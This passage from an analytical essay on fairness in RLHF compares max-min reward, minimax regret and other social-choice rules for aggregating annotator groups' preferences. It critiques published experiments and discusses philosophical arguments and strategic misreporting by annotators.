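The equal split also hides the main weakness of max-min training, which is that it can end up relying most on the reward model with the least data. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) replicated an experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues on film reviews, in which the majority wants positive reviews and the minority wants short ones. The minority's results got worse as its share of the data shrank, and it needed about 20% of the data to come close to parity with the majority. Their bound on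 the error in a group's reward shrinks with the square root of the group's number of comparisons, so the bound for a group with 1% of the data is about ten times what it would be with the full dataset.

Their remedy is to let the groups share part of the reward model. A shared layer learns a few traits from all the annotators' choices, and each group has its own weights on those traits. The policy still maximises the lowest reward, so the comparison isolates the effect of better reward estimates. They assume the developer knows which group each annotator belongs to.

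Mukherjee and colleagues tested this on film reviews, school arithmetic and single-turn dialogue. Their main results cover reviews and arithmetic, both with simulated preferences. GPT-2 writes the reviews. The majority wants them short, while the minority's score gives 70% of the weight to positive sentiment and 30% to brevity. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math solves arithmetic problems from the GSM8K dataset. Both groups give 20% of the weight to correctness, but the majority otherwise wants brevity and the minority wants detailed reasoning in a Socratic style. The table shows the minority's average score.

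| Minority share | Reviews, separate rewards | Reviews, shared layer | Arithmetic, separate rewards | Arithmetic, shared layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

A max-min policy trained on the true rewards scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on arithmetic. Even with a 20% minority, ordinary max-min training scored 0.135 lower on reviews because of errors in the learned rewards. The shared layer closed part of this gap at every minority share.

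The arithmetic results are less orderly. With a 5% minority, the shared layer raises the win rate against the policy with true rewards from 4.9% to 25.3%, but separate rewards do better at 15% and 20%. Separate rewards also do better with a 1% minority than they do with 5% or 10%, and the shared layer's score drops as the minority grows. A shortage of minority data explains none of these patterns. The paper's margins for the arithmetic scores, 0.002 to 0.004, are much smaller than the differences between these scores, so they probably don't include the variation between training runs.

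Mukherjee and colleagues also claim to prove that, with a shared layer, the error in each group's reward shrinks as the whole dataset grows. This can't be true in general. If a group contributed no comparisons, we could learn the common traits from other people's choices, but not how this group weighs them. The proof treats the error as the same for every group. A shared layer does still help, though less than they claim, because a small group's data then has to determine only a few weights (2 for reviews and 16 for arithmetic).

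A second result, on how much data max-min training needs, relies on the claim that the worst-off group is the one whose own best policy is most random. But which group is worst off depends on the constants added to each group's rewards. Comparisons don't determine these constants, and changing them doesn't affect a group's best policy.

Minimax regret has a different weakness with small groups: it ignores a type that EM-DPO has hardly learned. The language-model tests of minimax regret don't cover this case well, because the smallest group made up 15% of users on GlobalOpinionQA and 30% on MPI. Max-min training with separate rewards gave its worst results on reviews and arithmetic when a group's share was 10% or less.

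### What the majority gave up

In the test with three responses, the majority's regret rose from 0 under the reported pooled policy to 10 under the minimax policy, so more than half of the annotators lost two-thirds of what they could have had. The average loss across all annotators rose from about 7 to 10.

The majority lost hardly anything in the Tulu2-7B experiment. In 12 comparisons for the first group (three pairs of groups at four ratios), the single-reward policy beat the max-min policy only three times, and by at most 1.05 percentage points. Each win rate is based on 50 prompts, so a loss of several points is still possible, but a loss as large as the one in the three-response test is unlikely.

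The difference probably comes from the tasks. In the three-response test, giving more to one type means giving less to another. A film review, however, can be both short and positive. In the GPT-2 experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, 80% of the data came from people who wanted positive reviews. The max-min policy wrote reviews that were short and positive, while the single-reward policy wrote positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. Many disagreements about style allow a response that suits both groups, but a disagreement about whether to answer a question at all may leave much less room for one.

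Mukherjee and colleagues' main results cover only the minority, so they don't show what the majority lost when the shared layer raised the minority's score. A developer would need both figures to judge the method, particularly when the minority's share is only 1%, because a small loss per person in the majority could then add up to more than the minority gains.

The figures for the Tulu2-7B experiment also can't be converted into regrets. Its tables don't include a policy tuned to one group alone, so a group's win rate of 57% might be close to the best it could get or far below it. Including one such policy for each group would have let readers compare the groups' regrets as well as their win rates.

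### When each group can have its own answer

Some experiments on fairness between groups avoid the conflict that arises when groups who disagree share one policy. Ramesh and colleagues tuned Gemma 2B to minimise the worst-group loss on GlobalOpinionQA answers from several countries. They report better results for the worst-performing groups, and smaller differences in loss between groups, than with methods that don't adjust the groups' weights. Their prompts identify the group, so the model can answer each group differently. The results therefore support using worst-group weights to correct uneven learning, but they don't show how well a single answer could serve people who disagree.

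In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) went further and trained a separate reward model for each group. They simulated 60 raters, who made 971 comparisons on 20 prompts. One group of 20 preferred concise answers, another detailed ones, and a third technical and formal ones. The researchers then sorted the raters into three clusters by the content and length of the responses they chose, and trained a logistic-regression reward model on each cluster.

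| Accuracy | Single reward model | Separate reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 46.9% | 67.9% |
| Group 0 | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Group 1 | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Group 2 | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| Gap between best and worst | 15.9 points | 9.6 points |

All three groups had 20 raters, so group size can't explain why the single model was more accurate for group 1. Gopinadh and colleagues nonetheless call group 1 the majority and attribute its higher accuracy to its size. Group 1's preferences may instead be easier to learn from these data, or closer to a compromise between those of the other two groups.

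Averaging doesn't fully explain the low overall accuracy either. When three groups choose between two responses, at least two must agree. If raters follow their group's preference 80% to 85% of the time, as in this simulation, a model that always predicted the majority's choice would be right in at least 60% of cases. The single model was right in 46.9%, which is below chance. It had 768 input features and only about 730 training comparisons, so it may have fitted noise in the training data. Training on a larger dataset would show how much of the 21-point improvement comes from separating the groups.

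The smaller gap is also weak evidence of greater fairness. The test set contained roughly 80 comparisons per group, so the gap between two groups has a standard error of more than 7 points, which is larger than the reduction from 15.9 to 9.6 points. Group 1 gained 7.3 points, so no group did worse as the gap narrowed, but with separate reward models one group can improve without making another worse. Gopinadh and colleagues trained no policy, and the conflict between groups would return as soon as a developer had to produce one answer for all three.

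Even with such clearly defined groups, the clustering recovered them only partly, scoring 0.443 on the adjusted Rand index, where 1 is perfect agreement with the true groups and 0 is what chance would produce. Real annotators may not fall into three groups at all. The GlobalOpinionQA tests use answers from real survey respondents, but those people never compared two responses from a language model. In the tests on personality, film reviews, arithmetic and answer style, a program or GPT-4 made every choice.

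Researchers can't look up real annotators' true rewards, but they could measure regret more directly than by using the learned policies' implicit rewards. They could recruit new people, assign each to a type based on some initial choices, and then show them pairs of answers, one from the shared policy and one from the policy for their type. If members of one type preferred their own policy's answer 80% of the time and members of another did so 55% of the time, the shared policy would probably be serving the first type worse, assuming that the two types choose equally consistently.

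## What fairness across annotator groups should mean

The case for minimax regret as a standard of fairness rests on three premises:

- Each annotator type has a claim on the shared model.
- The strength of that claim is what the type loses when it gets the shared policy instead of its own best policy.
- The developer should give priority to the strongest claim, however few people hold it.

Together, these premises imply that the developer should make the largest regret as small as possible. Chidambaram and colleagues present minimax regret as a way to avoid severely underserving any group, but they argue for it mainly by comparing it with max-min reward. Someone who rejects max-min reward can still doubt any of the premises. A utilitarian, for example, can accept regret as the measure of each claim but want to add the claims up.

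### Whose claims count

Everyone the model affects has a claim to fair treatment, but the developer measures the regret of annotators. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) distinguish the *stakeholders*, everyone a system affects, from the smaller group who give feedback, and add that someone else may have to represent stakeholders such as small children and animals. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) say the generalisations a preference model has to make include one from sampled annotators to the wider population of users.

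Minimax regret handles one part of this problem well because the type shares don't affect the policy. It doesn't matter if a type makes up 30% of annotators but only 5% of users, whereas a developer who maximises average reward needs the right shares. But minimax regret doesn't protect a type of user with no annotators. If 1% of users belong to a type and the developer recruits 60 annotators at random from among the users, there is a 55% chance that none of them belongs to it. With 500 annotators the chance falls below 1%, though only about five would be expected to belong to the type, which may be too few for EM to learn its preferences.

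*Sortition*, which selects citizens' assemblies by lot so that they resemble the population, is one way to improve annotator recruitment. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) applies it to PRISM, a dataset of conversations with language models that also records the raters' preferences and demographics. Sortition can correct the proportions of groups that the developer can identify, which matters most for average reward. It helps with minimax regret only if it brings in a missing type of annotator.

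Developers can also lose an annotator type after recruiting it. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers reduce the labels for each comparison to a majority vote. Suppose 90% of annotators prefer A by 2 units and 10% prefer B by 6. A randomly chosen annotator then picks A 79% of the time, but the majority of a nine-person panel picks it 98% of the time, so the smaller type has almost disappeared from the data before EM begins.

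Recent work suggests that learned types would rarely match demographic groups. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an analysis of eight datasets in which age, gender, location, income, politics and education explained only a limited part of the variation between annotators. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) cites a finding that differences between individuals often exceed those between demographic groups. In a more direct test, *Beyond Demographics* (2025) reports that fine-tuned language models predicted people's judgements better from an identifier for each annotator than from demographics. Adding demographics to the identifier didn't improve the predictions, and the models didn't learn demographic patterns that carried over to new annotators.

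Demographics do carry some information. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) describes a model that turns each annotator's combination of demographic features into a vector, and trains the vectors so that annotators who label alike end up close together. On the paper's measure for age group, the vectors scored twice the chance level for hate speech and 2.7 times for toxic content, though some grouping by age is expected because age is one of the inputs. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) concludes that the effect of identity depends on the task, and warns against inferring a person's views from those of their group. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) criticises methods that only compare insiders with outsiders, because they miss differences within an identity group, for instance over whether a reclaimed slur is offensive. Demographics may predict choices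 between a model's answers better or worse than this research suggests, since much of it concerns judgements of hate speech and toxicity.

If everyone fitted their type exactly and asked the same mix of questions, the mismatch would hardly matter. Women's average loss, for example, would be a weighted average of the regrets of their types, so it couldn't exceed the largest of them. Minimax regret would then protect every demographic group without the developer having to name any, but this protection weakens as the types become cruder.

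### Merging and splitting types

A type's regret is an average over its members, so it can be low even when a minority loses a lot. Suppose EM-DPO merges everyone into one type in the population where 90% prefer A by 2 units and 10% prefer B by 6. A wins 79% of comparisons, so the merged type appears to prefer A by 1.3 units. If we ignore the penalty for leaving the reference policy, the type's own policy always gives A. A shared policy that always gives A therefore has a maximum measured regret of zero, even though 10% of people lose 6 units.

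Gopinadh and colleagues propose a standard of *procedural fairness*, which requires keeping distinct preferences separate while learning rewards. To do that, one must first find the groups, which their clustering did only partly.

Splitting a type into identical halves has no effect on minimax regret, because the largest of several numbers stays the same when one of them appears twice. Rules that give every type equal weight lack this advantage. If a developer averages the two types' rewards equally, B wins by 6 to 2, but if EM-DPO splits the larger type into four identical types, A wins by 8 to 6. Maximizing the product of the types' gains is just as sensitive, choosing A half the time with two types and 80% of the time after the split. Conitzer and colleagues mention a related requirement for online voting, that nobody should benefit from taking part under several accounts. Under minimax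 regret, extra accounts give no more weight to a type that EM has already found, though they could make a tiny group large enough for EM to find.

If the policy stays the same, splitting a type into groups that differ can raise the largest regret but never lower it. Splitting as far as possible would make every person her own type, which fits the common moral view that claims belong to people and not to statistical clusters. This is hard to put into practice, because the person with the most extreme estimate, perhaps by chance, would decide the outcome. The guarantee for types is a substitute for a guarantee to individuals, and its quality depends on how alike the members of each type are.

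### Ninety per cent against ten

In the original two-response example, the shares were 60% and 40%, and average reward and minimax regret both favoured B. Average reward favours A whenever type 2 makes up less than a quarter of the population, so it favours A when the shares are 90% and 10%. Minimax regret still gives B 75% of the time.

Among 1,000 people, the 100 members of type 2 lose a total of 600 units of reward if the policy always gives A. Under the minimax-regret policy, everyone loses 1.5 units, or 1,500 in total. If only one of the 1,000 belonged to type 2, the totals would be 6 and 1,500. Adding up the losses requires a unit of reward to mean the same for both types, but minimax regret requires this too, and a defender of the rule has to explain why the totals don't matter.

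The best-known argument for putting the worst-off first comes from the philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asks which principles people would choose behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing their own place in society. Under his *difference principle*, which *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* quotes, inequalities must be "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society". Rawls compares how well off people are, not how far each person falls short of what would suit her best, so his principle is closer to max-min reward than to minimax regret.

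Max-min reward fits Rawls's theory only loosely, though. Rawls measures advantage by rights, opportunities and income, which annotators' choices don't reveal. A type with low rewards may consist of wealthy people who are hard to please. He also thinks people are responsible for their own tastes, so an expensive taste doesn't entitle anyone to more. Under minimax regret, however, type 2 gets B more often the more strongly it wants B. Rawls also wrote his principles for the basic structure of society, and scholars dispute whether private companies belong to it.

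The economist John Harsanyi accepted the veil but drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that someone with an equal chance of being anybody should maximise her expected utility, which means choosing the policy with the highest average utility. In the 90/10 example, her expected loss is 0.6 if the model always gives A and 1.5 under minimax regret. In a 1975 reply to Rawls, Harsanyi imagines a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago that she can have only if she flies there at once. If she follows the max-min rule, she takes the job at home because the plane might crash.

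This objection also applies to minimax regret. Suppose the Chicago job is worth 10, the New York job 4 and death −100. Staying has a regret of 6 if the plane would have landed safely, and flying has a regret of 104 if it crashes. To minimize her largest expected regret, she should fly only about 5% of the time, however safe the plane is. Rawls would answer that the veil hides the probabilities too, but a developer who has estimated the type shares would be ignoring them if she used minimax regret.

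T. M. Scanlon's theory offers more support for regret. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he holds that a principle must be one that nobody could reasonably reject, and that only individuals' reasons for rejecting it count. In his example, Jones is receiving painful electric shocks in the transmitter room of a television station, and rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him however many people are watching, because no single viewer's complaint is nearly as strong as his. Such a complaint, like regret, is a loss relative to an alternative. The largest complaint is 6 if the model always gives A and 2 if it always gives B, whether type 2 has 100 members or one.

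Scanlon's view still differs from minimax regret in important ways. Regret compares the shared policy with a type's own best policy, even if that policy would be intolerable to everyone else. For Scanlon, a complaint has force only if others could accept the alternative. Randomising also equalises the losses only on average, so if complaints are about the answers people actually get, always giving B is easier to justify. Scanlon also lets a person's absolute position affect the force of her complaint in some cases.

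The Jones case also gets much of its force from how much worse electric shocks are than missing football. The choice is less clear when the losses are 6 and 2. In a 2014 article, the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve proposes adding up claims only if they are strong enough relative to the strongest competing claim. Preference data can't determine that threshold. If it is a quarter as strong, type 1's claims count and its 900 members outweigh type 2's 100, but if it is half as strong, they don't count and B wins.

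### What people choose behind a veil

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five online studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant harvested trees in a group of four, in fields of unequal density, and chose whether an AI assistant would follow the principle of helping the most disadvantaged members or of collecting as many trees as possible. Some participants knew which field they had when they chose, and others chose before they found out. The other three group members were computer programs, but participants learned this beforehand only in the fourth study.

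In four of the studies, the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged were 2.2 to 9.3 times as high for participants who didn't know their field as for those who did. The effect was not significant in the fifth, which labelled the options only "Principle A" and "Principle B". The researchers also asked participants what they would choose if they had a new field. In the second study, some participants faced a new field where their earlier choice would earn them less. Of the participants in this group who had first chosen without knowing their field, 66% of those who had favoured the disadvantaged kept their choice, compared with 29% of those who had favoured the largest harvest.

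Harsanyi might suspect that these participants were just cautious. In the first study, attitudes to risk explained 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while mentioning fairness explained 51%. But participants gave their reasons after choosing, so some may have been justifying choices they had made on other grounds. Mentions of fairness predicted choices even when participants knew the others were programs, which is odd if concern for other people was the motive.

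The results support giving priority to those who have the least, who may not be those with the largest regret. Weidinger and colleagues didn't offer minimax regret as an option, and in a task like theirs it could favour people who already have more. The assistant collects more in dense fields, so suppose its help is worth 10 trees to someone with a dense field and 4 to someone with a sparse one, and it can help only one of them. The person with the dense field loses more by going without, so a minimax-regret assistant would help her 71% of the time. Most participants behind the veil chose to prioritise the worst off instead. However, everyone's trees can be counted on one scale with a natural zero, and annotators' rewards have no such scale.

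### Preferences that may not deserve weight

Minimax regret gives weight to every preference in the data, whatever its content. If B is an abusive answer that one person in ten wants, minimax regret still produces it 75% of the time. If one person in a thousand preferred an abusive answer by 18 units and everyone else preferred a polite one by 2, the model would give the abusive answer 90% of the time. Average reward would favor the majority's answer in both cases. Because minimax regret ignores group size, it depends more than average reward does on somebody deciding which preferences to leave out.

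Even Harsanyi, who wanted to satisfy preferences on average, left out those based on malice or envy. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduces a dataset of diverse preferences called Community Alignment, also doesn't recommend steering models towards "any and all preferences", and mentions personalisation within bounds.

A ban on the harmful response has to apply to every type-specific policy as well as the shared model. Otherwise type 2 still has a regret of 6 on that prompt. Because regret is averaged over prompts, the minimax-regret policy would then compensate by favoring type 2's preferences more on other prompts.

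Someone who prefers a false answer because she believes it is true may lose nothing by her own standards if she gets the correct one. When annotators disagree about facts, their judgments are evidence of which answer is correct, so the number on each side should matter. If 101 independent annotators are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. Conitzer and colleagues cite research on voting over factual questions as one reason to consult many people, and raise the possibility of giving experienced evaluators more weight. Minimax regret would instead treat the mistaken minority as a type with a claim to its own answer.

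Some recorded preferences may be too unstable to support a claim. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) identifies 44 cases in PRISM in which an annotator scored the identical response to the identical prompt 15 to 90 points apart. The search included only differences of at least 15 points, so it shows that large reversals occur but not how often. Correcting such errors is also risky. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether developers who can replace stated preferences with "true" ones could use that power to remove inconvenient feedback.

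### Annotators who exaggerate

Annotators can raise their measured regret without lying about which response they prefer. Type 1 annotators prefer A by 2 units, so they normally pick it in 88% of comparisons. If they instead pick it in 399 of every 400, the developer estimates a gap of 6. She then gives A half the time instead of a quarter, which cuts type 1's true regret from 1.5 to 1 and raises type 2's to 3. Type 2 can exaggerate in the same way. If both types exaggerate up to the largest gap the developer's model can represent, the two responses become equally likely and the policy no longer depends on how strongly either type prefers its response.

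In a pooled fit, 1% of annotators can move a win rate by at most one percentage point, which limits this kind of manipulation. Under minimax regret, a coordinated 1% that EM fits as a separate type has as much influence as any other type with the same measured preferences.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study annotators who misreport their preferences to influence the final policy in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A method is *strategyproof* if no annotator can gain by misreporting. They prove that neither the max-min method of Chakraborty and colleagues nor a method that maximises the sum of rewards is strategyproof. In the worst case, one annotator can reduce the average reward under the second method almost to zero by pretending to care about a feature that matters to nobody.

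Requiring that annotators never gain by misreporting their preferences can also lower average reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k annotators, any method that meets this requirement, called strategyproofness, can end up with as little as 1/k of the best achievable average reward. The proof adapts a classic voting theorem, which says that a strategyproof rule must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options. Either kind of rule can produce a bad outcome for nearly everyone.

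To discourage strategic feedback, Kleine Buening and colleagues estimate each annotator's reward function separately and take the median weight on each feature. The ratings example from Conitzer and colleagues shows why a median helps. If one annotator thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 and two others give it 6, she can lower the average from 5 to 4 by rating it 0, but the median stays at 6. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that their method is approximately strategyproof if, among other conditions, the policy can adjust each feature independently of the others.

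The median resists exaggeration because it doesn't depend on how strong the extreme preferences are. In the 90/10 example, the median annotator prefers A by 2 units, so a median rule always gives A and type 2 loses all 6 units. A developer who wants to protect a small group with strong preferences has to let reported strength matter, and people can then gain by overstating it. Paid annotators may have little reason to exaggerate, especially if they don't know how the developer will use their choices. Conitzer and colleagues compare relying on such ignorance to relying on secrecy for computer security.

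### Other rules for the same population

The table applies several rules to the 90/10 example. It omits the penalty for leaving the reference policy and sets each type's reward for its less preferred response to zero.

| Rule | Probability of A | Regret of type 1 | Regret of type 2 | Average loss per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 100% | 0 | 6 | 0.60 |
| Average reward, no type loses more than 3 | 50% | 1 | 3 | 1.20 |
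| Minimax regret | 25% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.50 |
| Leximin on rewards | 75% | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.90 |
| Nash welfare, one factor per type | 50% | 1 | 3 | 1.20 |
| Nash welfare, one factor per person | 90% | 0.2 | 5.4 | 0.72 |
| Reproducing the spread of opinion | 90% | 0.2 | 5.4 | 0.72 |
| A separate policy for each user | depends on user | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding a floor to average reward gives the developer a range of compromises. With a limit of 6 units on any type's loss, the rule is plain average reward, and with a limit of 1.5 it is minimax regret. Lowering the limit by one unit raises the average loss by 0.2. The rule weights types by their size until some type's loss reaches the limit, and then protects that type. Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing such hybrid principles because people in some earlier veil-of-ignorance experiments preferred a guaranteed minimum combined with maximisation.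 The developer must still justify the limit and needs to know each type's share.

*Leximin* first makes the lowest reward as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. With two types it gives the same result as max-min reward here, but applying the same idea to regrets fixes a problem with minimax regret. Suppose a second, equally common prompt matters only to a third type, which prefers one answer by 1 unit. Averaged over both prompts, types 1 and 2 lose at least 0.75 each, and the third type can't lose more than 0.5. Its loss is never the largest, so minimax regret doesn't favor giving it the answer it prefers, even though doing so would make no other type worse off. The penalty would keep the model at the reference policy on that prompt, whereas leximin applied to regrets would give the third type its preferred answer.

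*Nash welfare*, the product of the parties' gains, depends heavily on what counts as a party. If each type is a party, A and B are equally likely. If each person is a party, A's probability equals type 1's share. It doesn't matter in either case that type 2's preference is three times as strong.

A model can also reproduce the spread of opinion, giving each answer as often as people favour it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work that uses global survey data to train models towards national distributions of opinion. This suits a model meant to simulate a survey, but it is less attractive for an assistant that different groups share, because a type 2 user would get the answer she wants one time in ten. Conitzer and colleagues suggest listing several typical answers in a single response, which can work for contested opinions but not for a dispute over whether the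 answer should be short.

In the 90/10 example, the Borda count, which the pooled fit approximates, ranks A first despite type 2's strong objection. Pooling therefore does not guarantee a compromise, although Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable responses over polarising ones, and report the criticism that it rewards blandness.

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should choose among such rules openly, using *social choice theory*, the study of combining many people's preferences into one decision. They expect this to make systems fairer, more accurate on factual questions and more widely accepted. In one of their proposals, a jury ranks the same set of responses, and an explicit rule combines the rankings before any reward model uses them. Another uses stakeholders' personal features to predict how a representative sample of them would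 rate each response, then combines the predicted ratings. The findings in *Beyond Demographics* suggest that the second proposal would be difficult if those features are mainly demographic.

Social choice theory alone doesn't determine which rule to use. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 voters rank three options, and three respected voting methods produce three different winners. *Anonymity*, the standard requirement that swapping two people's ballots must not change the result, doesn't settle the 90/10 case either. Minimax regret satisfies it, because swapping two annotators' complete records doesn't change the policy. But the 100 members of type 2 still have more influence on the outcome than the 900 members of type 1.

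A separate policy for each user would remove the conflict if the developer could recognise each user's type. Even if she misclassifies 20% of each type, type 1 loses 0.4 units on average and type 2 loses 1.2, and both do better than under minimax regret. But small types are hard to recognise. With shares of 90% and 10%, giving B to an unknown user raises that user's expected reward only if the chance that the user belongs to type 2 is more than 25%. A clue about the user has to be more than three times as common in type 2 as in type 1 to raise the probability that far. *PRISM-X* (2026) tests personalisation based on demographics, on users' own descriptions of their preferences and on profiles written by a language model. In one of its examples, the user's description is about the value of teamwork, which would help little in predicting whether he wants a long or short answer.

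Conitzer and colleagues compare building separate AI systems for different groups to a dinner party that splits up because its members can't agree on a restaurant. Splitting up can be better than forcing a minority to eat somewhere it dislikes, but it can also divide people unnecessarily, and the separate systems might come into conflict. Some institutions can't split. A national government that adopts one system for all its citizens still has to decide how much the 90% should give up for the 10%.
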